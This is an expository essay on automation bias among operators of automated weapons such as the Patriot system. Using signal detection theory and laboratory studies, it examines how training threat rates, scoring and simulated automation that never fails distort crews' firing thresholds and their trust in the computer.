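# Automation bias in weapon systems: how training cues and feedback shape operators' behaviour

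## Automated weapons, their operators and their trainers

An automated weapon system is one in which a computer does part of the work of finding, identifying and attacking a target. Air defence adopted such systems early because fast aircraft and missiles leave people little time to work out an interception by hand. The US Army's Patriot missile system, in service since 1984, can detect an object in the sky, label it hostile and launch at it without any human action. Its crew mostly watches the consoles and occasionally intervenes. Real attacks are rare, so the crew learns the job largely from simulations, which can teach things that are false in the field. In 2003, Patriot crews whose training had taught them to trust the system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Such attacks on one's own or allied forces are called friendly fire.

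### From detection to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, eight launchers and an engagement control station, a truck-mounted cabin that holds the weapon's computer and the crew's consoles. The US Army sets out the official firing sequence in a handbook chapter, *Patriot Air Defense System*. The radar searches its part of the sky and detects an object. The computer then creates a track, a record of that object, which the crew sees as a symbol with a position, a speed and a classification.

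Classification determines whether an object is an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer does this largely from how the object moves. Identification determines whose it is and labels it unknown, friendly or hostile. Some of the evidence comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. A missing reply alone is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder does not reply either. The crew can let the computer identify objects or do it by hand, and a separate setting governs firing. The crew also uses information the radar cannot supply, such as the rules of engagement and reports from the battalion. At the battalion, a tactical director oversees several batteries and discusses identification with the brigade on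 one voice line, while an assistant handles engagements on another.

In semi-automatic mode the weapon fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the computer fires by sending a launch command to a launcher by cable or radio. The radar then picks up the outgoing missile, and the computer steers it towards the target until the missile's own seeker takes over. The operator can still abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

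A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode, which fires by default, came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything the radar detected would be an attack. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where misclassification is far more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and engaging them is too intricate, for a person to take part in each step. Hawley complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement while it runs.

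Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, reproduce a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step 1 the computer offers no help, and at step 10 it does everything and ignores the operator. At step 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, and at step 6 it allows the operator a limited time to veto. Patriot's two modes fit steps 5 and 6, but the operator's job differs a good deal between them. Hawley and colleagues explain the difference using Sheridan's distinction between sharing control, where the person and the computer handle different parts of the task at once, and trading it, where the computer replaces the person for a while. A Patriot operator who switches to automatic for a ballistic missile is trading control.

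The operator's remaining job is supervisory control, which means monitoring a process that a computer runs and intervening when needed. Hawley thinks people do this badly because it demands long vigilance and an up-to-date grasp of the situation from someone with little to do. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators also learn about the outside world mostly through the computer's display, and those in a closed cabin cannot look outside to check whether a symbol is an airliner.

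### Automation bias and its relatives

Automation bias is accepting what an automated system reports or recommends instead of checking other available evidence. It leads to omission and commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when a crew overlooks an attacker that the computer has labelled friendly. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the automation, as when an operator authorises fire on an airliner because the system has labelled it hostile. The definition of a commission error does not quite fit automatic mode, where an operator can accept a wrong label by doing nothing and the system will still fire.

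Automation bias is often confused with overtrust and complacency. Overtrust is trusting a system more than its reliability in the situation warrants. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. Because overtrust is a belief and complacency is a behaviour, an operator can have one without the other. For example, an operator may doubt the machine and still fail to check it because they have to answer the radio. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It occurs in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

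The word "warrants" makes that definition hard to apply. Nobody should check a nearly perfect system every second, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. A researcher can call a miss an error of judgement only if better evidence was in plain view during the task and the operator knew it.

### The 1999 experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 in which eighty undergraduates each sat alone at a computer running a simplified cockpit. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, her report to NASA on the same research programme. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a needle entered the red. A gauge went back to normal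 after ten seconds, so a student who did not look in time missed the event.

Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. After two practice runs with feedback, every student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes each, with 100 events in total. The aid gave a correct prompt on 88 of them. It stayed silent on six, where students could make an omission error, and gave a wrong directive on another six, where they could make a commission error. Both groups faced the six events the aid missed, so the researchers could compare the groups directly on those events.

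| Events (average per student) | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 events with no prompt | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 3.92 followed | no directive to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students with only the instruments missed 3 per cent of them. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the aid's wrong directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the published paper, gives the same three rates. In her discussion, Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on the unflagged events as 65 per cent, but her own average implies 59. The scoring was lenient, since any response to an unflagged event, even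 pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing it.

The aided group still did better overall, as the last row of the table shows. On events with a correct prompt, the aid raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points. On the other twelve, subtracting one row from another gives about 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without it, a fall of about 52 points. If those rates held, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation gives all events equal weight and assumes that the students would not become more wary as failures increased. In air defence, however, shooting down one friendly aircraft can outweigh many correct labels.

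The students underrated the aid. It was right 94 per cent of the time both in announcing events and in its directives, but on average they put both figures at about 82 per cent. They followed it anyway, which is a good reason to distinguish automation bias from overtrust. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Those who thought that it gave more wrong directives made fewer errors, but it is unclear which caused which, since the students filled in the questionnaire afterwards and anyone who had noticed its mistakes would naturally rate it lower.

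Undergraduates with ten minutes of practice have far less experience than a professional crew, but Aviation Today also describes simulated flights in which experienced people behaved similarly. Airline pilots saw a false engine-fire message, and virtually all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Afterwards the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to act on. Neither group was operating a weapon, where there is less time and a wrong action can kill. The experiments establish that people have this tendency, but they do not show how strong it is in a missile crew.

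### What a training system consists of

Skitka's apparatus had most of the parts of a weapon trainer, on a small scale. Its list of 100 events was the scenario, the script of what happens and when. In an air-defence trainer, the scenario sets how many aircraft appear, where they come from, how many are hostile and how long the quiet periods last.

The script appears to the crew as simulated tracks and simulated IFF replies. These are simulated threat indicators when they suggest an attack. The term covers any artificial sign of a threat in training, including a warning tone or a target box drawn on a display. The scenario's author chooses whether a friendly aircraft answers the IFF query, and whether it flies as an airliner normally would or strays off its route.

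A trainer also has a model of the automation, which stands in for the weapon's own computer. Skitka and her colleagues built failures into theirs at a known rate. A trainer's model may instead follow the computer's specification, in which case it will classify every track correctly. Even when a trainer runs the weapon's real software, the software's flaws will not show if the scripted tracks include no interference or ambiguous aircraft.

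Crews are scored on attackers destroyed, friendly aircraft hit, time taken and whether they performed the steps in the right order. In the debrief, an instructor reviews the run with the crew and can ask what evidence they had for each shot. A score of "hostile destroyed" is the same whether the operator checked the track or just agreed with the label, so the debrief may be the only place where anyone finds out which happened.

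Armies deliver this training in several ways. Classroom simulators reproduce the consoles, or only the displays, away from the weapon. They are cheap to run and can repeat a rare event as often as an instructor likes, but Hawley doubts that they can do the most important thing, preparing people for extreme situations. Those are the situations in which a skilled human has to step in, and they are hard to script because most of them have not happened yet.

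Embedded training runs on the operational equipment itself, with simulated tracks fed to its displays. Supervisory control makes this easy because the crew already sees the world as symbols, so a simulated symbol can look just like a real one. Crews can practise wherever the weapon is, including on deployment, but the equipment must then show them clearly which tracks are real.

Live exercises use real aircraft and real radar, and in some of them crews fire missiles, as Patriot soldiers did near El Paso during Roving Sands in 1997. They include the clutter and garbled radio calls that a script leaves out. Because they are expensive, each crew gets few of them. The aircraft playing the enemy generally belong to the crew's own side.

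### What trainees learn without being told

With every trainer, operators learn the official subject and also pick up a picture of the world that is not in the syllabus. When that picture is inaccurate, the result is distorted learning, meaning habits or expectations that suit the training system but cause errors in the field.

Crews learn from training scenarios how often to expect threats. The threat rate, the share of tracks that are truly hostile, tends to be high in training because instructors have limited simulator time and rarely use it on scenarios without threats. A crew that has met an attacker in every session may lower its firing threshold, the amount of evidence it needs before it shoots.

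Crews learn how far to rely on the machine from the model of the automation used in training. Hawley argues that trust should grow through experience and vary with the situation, so that crews know when to check a label. If the computer is never wrong in training, crews do not get that experience and learn that checking is wasted effort.

Trainees learn from the simulated tracks which cues matter. If every hostile aircraft in the script flies fast and ignores the IFF query, while every friendly one answers, trainees will do well by looking only at speed and the IFF reply. They will get no practice with a friendly jet that flies fast and doesn't answer.

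Trainees learn from scoring what the organisation rewards, whatever their instructor says about judgement. Hawley writes that, before 2003, carrying out set drills correctly had become the working measure of a Patriot crew's readiness for duty. A crew could pass by completing each step on time, and it earned no credit for doubting the computer.

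## How threat rates and scoring set the threshold for firing

Signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, can be used to calculate how far a high threat rate and a scoring scheme lower a crew's firing threshold. Psychologists have used it to study radiologists looking for tumours and security officers looking for weapons in luggage. Its main use is to measure people's ability to tell targets from harmless objects separately from the amount of evidence they want before they act. Training can change how much evidence a crew wants without making the crew any better at telling friend from enemy.

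### Sensitivity and the firing threshold

Suppose an operator could reduce everything known about a track (its speed, height, route and IFF reply) to a single number for how hostile it looks. Hostile tracks would usually get higher numbers than harmless ones, but the two groups would overlap, because a lost airliner and an attacker can produce similar tracks. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the overlap with faces. An angry person usually scowls more than a calm one, but a given scowl could come from either.

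The simplest version of the theory treats harmless and hostile tracks as two bell curves with the same spread, or standard deviation. Positions are measured in standard deviations from the average harmless track. The average hostile track's position, called d' ("d-prime"), is the operator's sensitivity. At a d' of 0 the operator is guessing. At 2 the curves still overlap noticeably, and at 4 they hardly overlap. A better radar or a quick answer from the battalion raises d'.

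On this scale, the firing threshold is the number above which the operator engages. Engaging a hostile track is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Engaging a harmless track is a false alarm, here called a false engagement, and leaving it alone is a correct hold. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false engagements, and raising it reduces both. With d' fixed, an operator can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

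Researchers can also work backwards from an operator's hit rate and false-alarm rate to d' by converting both rates into standard deviations and subtracting the second from the first. Someone who hits 84 per cent of targets and wrongly fires at 16 per cent of harmless objects scores +1 and −1, which gives a d' of 2. If a training course raises hits to 95 per cent and false alarms to 38 per cent, d' is still about 2, so the trainees have only become more willing to fire.

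### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold for firing depends on the threat rate, p, and on the value of each outcome. If a track is hostile, firing gains the value of a hit and avoids the penalty for a miss. If it is harmless, holding fire gains the value of a correct hold and avoids the penalty for a false engagement. Firing is better when the track is likely enough to be hostile that the expected gain from firing on a hostile track outweighs the expected loss from firing on a harmless one.

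Before the operator looks at the track, the odds that it is hostile are p/(1 − p). The evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often hostile tracks produce that evidence than harmless tracks do. The operator should therefore fire when the likelihood ratio exceeds a value B:

B = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct hold + cost of a false engagement) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

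For two bell curves of equal spread, the likelihood ratio at evidence x is e raised to the power (d'x − d'²/2). Setting this equal to B and taking natural logarithms gives the threshold:

threshold = ln(B) / d' + d' / 2

The d'/2 term is the midpoint between the average harmless track and the average hostile one. The ln(B)/d' term raises the threshold from there when attackers are rare or false engagements are heavily penalised, and lowers it when attackers are common or misses are heavily penalised. This shift shrinks as d' grows, so a crew with excellent evidence loses less by misjudging the threat rate.

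The formula gives the firing threshold that an ideal operator would choose. Operators don't calculate it at the console, but a crew could get close to it by trial and error if it kept learning how its decisions turned out.

### Trained at 50 per cent, deployed at 1 per cent

If a crew with a d' of 2 trains on scenarios in which half the tracks are hostile and all four outcomes matter equally, B is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best threshold is 1.0. At that threshold, the crew engages 84 per cent of the attackers and 16 per cent of the harmless tracks. No one could do better in that simulator with the same evidence.

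If the crew then deploys to a place where it sees 1,000 tracks, 10 of them hostile, and keeps its threshold, it engages about 8 hostile tracks and about 157 harmless ones. Roughly one engagement in twenty is therefore against a hostile track. The crew can tell the two groups apart as well as before, but a track right at the threshold, which was equally likely to be hostile or harmless in training, now has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1.

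With equal payoffs, the best threshold for this field is 3.3, since B is now 99. In every 1,000 tracks, a crew that uses it engages about 1 of the 10 hostile tracks and, on average, about 0.5 harmless ones. It makes about 9.5 errors, nearly all of them misses, while a crew that never fired would make 10. If a miss and a false engagement are equally bad, the weapon is barely worth having at a d' of 2 and a threat rate of 1 per cent.

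A miss is usually worse than a false engagement, because a missile that gets through can kill a barracks full of soldiers. Suppose that a miss is 100 times as bad, and count only the errors. B falls to 0.99 and the best threshold returns to 1.0, where the training had put it. The errors of the crew with the low threshold now do as much harm as about 316 false engagements, and those of the crew with the high threshold as much as about 903. Whether a low threshold is a fault therefore depends on the threat rate and on how bad each error is, and a crew can't work out the second from a simulator. Commanders have to supply that ratio through the rules of engagement, and the right ratio for a ballistic missile over a barracks is surely wrong for an aircraft near an airline route.

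The threat rate also changes how often the computer's hostile labels are correct. Suppose a system labels 95 per cent of hostile tracks hostile and mislabels 5 per cent of harmless ones as hostile. In a training scenario where half the tracks are hostile, 95 out of 100 hostile labels are correct, so accepting them without checking is a sensible habit. Among the 1,000 field tracks, the same system labels about 9 or 10 attackers and about 50 harmless tracks hostile, so only about one hostile label in six is correct. A crew can therefore learn automation bias in training even if the machine's error rates are the same there as in the field.

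Crews also get threat rates from briefings. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008) describes a pilot who has heard that only the enemy is north of a certain river and who may fire too early at the first thing seen there. In the formula, that briefing sets p to 1 and B to 0, so the threshold drops without limit and no evidence that the target is friendly could be enough to stop the pilot firing.

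Greitzer and Andrews think expectations of this kind played a major part in an attack near Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003. A Marine captain gave two American A-10 pilots blanket approval to attack an area without realising that dozens of Marines were in it. Ten Marines died, although investigators couldn't establish whether American or Iraqi fire had killed them. Greitzer and Andrews take the case from a newspaper report and warn that accounts of such incidents are prone to bias, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

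### Scoring as payoff

Instructors also set payoffs whenever they write a mark scheme. Suppose a trainer awards 10 points for a hit, takes off 10 for a miss, takes off 5 for engaging a friendly aircraft and gives nothing for a correct hold. The scheme penalises friendly fire but still encourages firing, because the difference between firing and holding is 20 points when the track is hostile and only 5 when it is harmless. With half the tracks hostile, B is 0.25 and the threshold that maximises the score is 0.3. A crew using that threshold engages 95 per cent of attackers and about 38 per cent of harmless tracks.

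A more careful crew, with a threshold of 1.0, would average about 302 points per 100 tracks, compared with about 360 for the crew that shoots at more than a third of the friendly aircraft. An instructor who ranks crews by points would therefore hold up the wrong crew as the example.

The table applies each threshold to the same 1,000 field tracks. It also includes a crew with a d' of 4, which has much better evidence and sets its own best threshold for each situation.

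| What the crew's threshold is best for | Engaged at d' = 2 | Engaged at d' = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tracks hostile, equal payoffs | 8.4 hostile, 157 harmless | 9.8 hostile, 23 harmless |
| 1 per cent hostile, equal payoffs | 1.0 hostile, 0.5 harmless | 8.0 hostile, 0.8 harmless |
| 1 per cent hostile, a miss 100 times as costly | 8.4 hostile, 158 harmless | 9.8 hostile, 23 harmless |
| Half the tracks hostile, the mark scheme above | 9.5 hostile, 376 harmless | 9.9 hostile, 49 harmless |

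Better evidence limits the damage from a badly set threshold but doesn't eliminate it. Even at a d' of 4, the crew that has learned from the mark scheme engages about five harmless tracks for every hostile one.

In principle, an instructor could use scoring to cancel out an unrealistic threat rate. For a crew that trains on scenarios where half the aircraft are hostile to adopt the threshold of 3.3, the penalty for engaging a friendly aircraft would have to be 1,980 points instead of 5. I doubt any instructor would set such a penalty, though shooting practice that rewards holding fire changes the same ratio. Patriot's rote drills give no credit for correctly holding fire.

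People and animals respond to payoffs in roughly this way. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* treats the effect of reward on monkeys' choices as a shift in threshold. Given the same evidence, the monkeys more often choose the answer with the larger reward. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward makes people less likely to miss rare targets.

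Feedback that exaggerates one kind of error has a similar effect. A 2026 review by Caruso, Fox and colleagues summarises two experiments that show this. In one, Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that some of their correct "nothing there" answers had been misses, and these people lowered their thresholds and found more of the rare targets. In the other, Kunar and colleagues had people look for cancers in mammograms and overstated their misses in summaries after each block of images. These people became so ready to report a cancer that the usual effect of rarity reversed. An instructor who spends the whole debrief on the one attacker that got through may affect a missile crew in much the same way.

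### Rare targets in visual search

Most of the experimental evidence on threat rates comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues published the best-known result in 2005, from an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

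These misses seem to come mainly from a higher threshold for reporting a target, rather than from a reduced ability to see one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1 to 30 per cent of trials had a target with one in which 40 to 60 per cent did. The threshold was much higher when targets were rare, by 1.80 on a scale whose unit is roughly the spread between individuals (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, with an interval that included zero. The threshold shifted more when the gap between the two target rates was bigger, as the formula implies. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

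The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when disappointing results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the publications gave too little data. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

People may also move their thresholds less than the formula implies. If sensitivity stayed the same in the 2005 experiment, the rise in misses from 7 to 30 per cent means the threshold moved by about 0.95 standard deviations of the evidence. Under the formula, the fall in the target rate from 50 to 1 per cent should have moved it by 2.3 if d' is 2, or 1.5 if d' is 3. The comparison is rough, because people searching a cluttered image also miss targets by giving up too soon. But a crew that moved only part of the way from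 its training threshold would still engage far too many harmless tracks.

Unlike baggage screeners, air-defence crews such as Patriot operators mostly have to decide what a track is and rarely have to find it. The most similar laboratory work uses classification tasks, in which people sort items one at a time and feedback makes a large difference.

### When most targets are enemies

Visual search experiments mostly examine what happens when targets become rare. Kyle Wilson, William Helton and their colleagues at the University of Canterbury studied the opposite case, in which nearly everyone a shooter meets is an enemy. They started from the Sustained Attention to Response Task, a computer test in which digits appear one at a time and people respond to every digit except 3. About 89 per cent of the digits require a response, and people often respond to the 3 by mistake.

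Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes*, turned the test into a room-clearing exercise. Students with infrared guns moved through nine zones on one floor of a building, and in each zone a research assistant pointed a gun at them. Assistants in hats were foes and those without were friends. Every student did the exercise with 11, 50 and 89 per cent foes, and had 36 encounters at each level.

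The students shot 3.6 per cent of the friends when 11 per cent of the people were foes, 4.8 per cent when half were, and 23.5 per cent when 89 per cent were. They shot every foe. The sharp rise at 89 per cent made the researchers suspect a tipping point somewhere between 50 and 89 per cent. If so, training with equal numbers of friends and foes might add little to the risk of shooting friends.

The analysis covers only seven students, though, so one person could change the results. In the 89 per cent condition each student met only four friends, so the 23.5 per cent amounts to about seven mistaken shots. An eighth student took part but was left out, because of extreme results according to the 2014 paper and for failing to follow instructions according to the fuller 2015 report.

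A second, better-controlled experiment, reported in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015), had 13 students stand at one end of a hallway and watch a doorway 5.8 metres away. Every four seconds an assistant in a balaclava stepped into view for about a second and a half. The assistant wore a cap backwards to mark an enemy and forwards to mark a friend. Each student did 180 trials in which 89 per cent of the figures were enemies and 180 in which 11 per cent were, as well as computer versions that used digits.

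| | 89 per cent enemies | 11 per cent enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Friends shot | 32.7% | 1.2% |
| Enemies not shot | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Average time to fire | 1,111 milliseconds | 1,248 milliseconds |
| Wrong responses, computer version | 55.4% | 0.3% |

Students who fired faster also shot more friendly targets, with a correlation of −0.64 between response time and errors. Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues later gave 30 people computer tasks in which 50, 65, 80 or 95 per cent of items called for a response (*Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, 2016). Reaction times fell as that percentage rose.

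A simple shift in threshold doesn't explain the 2015 results. If only the threshold had dropped, students should have missed noticeably fewer enemies as they shot more friends, but they were already missing almost none. The group averages imply a d' of about 4.5 when enemies were rare and about 3.0 when they were common, so the students seem to have become worse at telling friends from enemies. Their speed is a likely reason, since someone who fires sooner has taken in less evidence. Wilson and colleagues attribute the errors to a motor habit, in which pulling the trigger becomes the default after a run of enemies and the shooter can't stop in time when a friend appears.

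This may not carry over to a missile console. A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode goes through several steps to authorise a launch, which gives more opportunity to reconsider than pulling a trigger does. A crew that has authorised thirty simulated launches in a row might still authorise the thirty-first by habit. In automatic mode the operator has no shot to suppress, because the system fires unless the operator intervenes, and the danger is that holding fire takes effort.

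### How quickly people readjust

Wilson's students changed their behaviour within minutes in the room-clearing exercise. They had a two-minute break between conditions, then 36 encounters at the new rate. Nobody told them how they were doing, but they could see who had a hat on, so the new rate was obvious almost at once. Someone who learns whether each track was hostile needs to see very few tracks to reject a false belief about the threat rate. If half of all tracks were hostile, ten in a row would be harmless only about once in a thousand times.

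In the field, operators often don't learn whether a track was hostile. A track that leaves radar coverage without attacking was probably harmless, but nobody confirms it. An operator with a d' of 2 and a threshold of 1.0 who counted the hostile-looking tracks would find about 165 in every 1,000, and would conclude that one track in six was an attacker when the real figure is one in a hundred.

Without reliable feedback, people adjust their thresholds much less. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was 0.97 larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right than in experiments without feedback, although the estimate is imprecise (interval 0.08 to 1.86). They also describe a study by Lyu and colleagues in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups raised their thresholds when cancer cells were rare and they received feedback,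 but neither did so reliably without feedback. Song and Wolfe found the same when people watched for road hazards.

In some classification tasks, people lower their threshold as a category becomes rarer, although they should raise it. Levari and colleagues had people sort items one at a time, without feedback, while one category became rarer. People began to include items in that category that they would earlier have left out. An operator who did this on a quiet deployment would increasingly classify ordinary traffic as hostile.

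The closest laboratory parallel to training followed by deployment comes from Wolfe's group. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* counts seven methods that the group tried to stop people missing rare targets. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts of common targets with feedback into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. People kept the lower threshold from the bursts in the stretches that followed, so they detected more targets but also raised more false alarms. Screening organisations can use the method deliberately, by inserting artificial threats into live work, when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A missile crew that goes from a busy simulator with a full debrief to a quiet sector with no feedback gets the same sequence by accident, and a false alarm can lead it to fire on an airliner.

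Wolfe's bursts and test periods took place close together, but a crew may go weeks between its last simulator session and its first real alert. None of these experiments shows how many tracks or days a crew would need to readjust. Telling the crew that real attacks are rare may not be enough either. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations affect search differently depending on whether people formed them from experience or took them from instructions.

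### From students to weapon crews

None of the experiments above used weapon crews. Wilson's participants were undergraduates with little or no experience of firearms, and the 2014 paper recommends studies with professional soldiers. The professionals in Caruso and colleagues' review were radiologists and airport security officers, whose usual mistake is to miss what they are looking for.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, come closer to the military case. They analysed data from 36 serving American personnel with formal training in searching sonar images of the sea floor for threats. In real work, operators often search an entire set of data without finding a threat, but each simulated set contained ten targets. The fatigue study needed targets to measure detection, but its design shows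 how easily a simulator can present far more threats than the job does. Because every set had the same number of targets, the experiment can't show how a higher threat rate affects an operator's threshold.

Some evidence suggests that the laboratory tasks measure something relevant to soldiers. *Examining cognition in action*, a 2025 study of soldiers, reports that results on laboratory attention tasks predicted results on combat drills in augmented reality. This finding is about differences between individuals, and a task can rank soldiers correctly but still misestimate the effect of a threat rate. Results also vary with the set-up. *Real life does not always get in the way* (Edgar, 2020) contrasts two experiments that used the same verbal memory task to add mental load. Head and Helton found that it increased wrong responses on the sustained attention task, while Munnik and colleagues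 did not find an increase.

Greitzer and Andrews reviewed the research in 2008 with military training in mind. They criticised typical scenarios for letting trainees practise set responses to expected threats, and they wanted scenarios with incomplete information and surprises. They acknowledged that it was unclear whether a simulation could reproduce the expectations and stress of a battlefield well enough to test such training, and that researchers had few valid answers about whether better training reduces the bias.

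## What operators learn from automation that never fails in training

In training, a crew learns both how often attackers appear and how often the weapon's computer makes mistakes. If the trainer's computer cannot make mistakes, the crew can reasonably conclude from its experience that the computer deserves complete trust, but that experience doesn't show how reliable the computer will be in combat.

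### How trust grows with each correct output

Much of an operator's trust in a machine is learned trust, which comes from experience with the particular system, though some people are more inclined to trust machines than others. Hutchinson and colleagues tracked how learned trust develops in three experiments, in which 260 Australian students classified ships on a map with the help of an automated aid. For each ship, a student chose one of six types, saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. The student also used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid would be right about the next ship. The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one condition, it fell from 95 to 55 per cent after 40 ships.

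Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, summarise these results and compare several mathematical models of learning. On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The aid's most recent results had a large effect. A simple formula called the delta rule produces this kind of learning:

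new estimate = old estimate + a × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, a, sets how far one result moves the estimate. Older results gradually count for less. Someone who gave every result equal weight could instead use (number right + 1) / (number of results + 2). The table shows both methods from a starting estimate of 50 per cent, with a learning rate of 0.1 chosen only for illustration.

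| What the operator has seen | Estimate, recent results weigh more | Estimate, all results weigh the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50 correct outputs | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Then one error | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| Then 10 correct outputs | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| 10 more correct outputs | 98.8% | 97.3% |

Under both the delta rule and equal weighting, fifty correct outputs bring the operator close to certainty that the automation is reliable. With the delta rule, a single error lowers the operator's estimate by ten points, but twenty correct outputs almost erase the drop. With equal weighting, an error reduces the estimate less, but the effect lasts longer. Strickland and colleagues note that an earlier equal-weight model by Wang and colleagues fitted some people's estimates reasonably well, while others changed their estimates faster than it predicted.

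Fifty correct outputs in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time will produce such a run about once in thirteen attempts. This calculation also doesn't account for differences between training and the field. A thousand correct labels on clean simulated tracks don't show how the computer will label a real aircraft whose transponder has failed.

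### Why checking comes to look like wasted effort

Checking a label takes time, and it only helps when the label is wrong. If a check always catches a wrong label, it is worth making when

(chance that the label is wrong) × (harm a wrong label would do) > (cost of the check)

In a trainer where the computer is never wrong, checking prevents no errors, so even a two-second check is a loss and may show up as a slower time on the score sheet. In the field, an unchecked error can kill an aircrew. Suppose an operator would accept 1,000 short delays to prevent one wrong engagement. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the computer is wrong more than once in 1,000 labels. An operator who learned by the delta rule in the table would estimate the error rate to be below that after about 60 correct labels and stop checking. An operator who gave every label equal weight would take about 1,000.

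The best-known experiment on this decline used automation that did fail. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a simplified flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, had already described the main experiment in more detail. Each person used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to move fuel between tanks, while an automated routine monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted.

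Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the routine caught a fault, a red light came on and the gauge returned to normal. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the operator had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. The routine always caught 14 of the 16 faults for some participants, always caught 9 for others, and alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block for a third group.

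Participants whose routine alternated in reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those whose routine had constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap was statistically significant in every block after the first ten minutes. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not match the others.

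Whether the constant routine missed two faults per block or seven made no detectable difference. This is hard to reconcile with the inequality above, because people should check more when a system misses nearly half the faults. The main experiment had only 24 participants, however, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers' explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and stop questioning it if it keeps behaving the same way. On that account, consistent automation makes operators complacent even when it performs poorly.

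The apparatus may have been another cause. If an operator missed a fault, the green light stayed on and the gauge corrected itself after ten seconds, so an operator who was not looking got no sign of the fault. That operator could use a routine that failed seven times in ten minutes and conclude that it hardly ever failed. A missile crew that accepts a wrong label on a track is in much the same position if the track then flies out of range.

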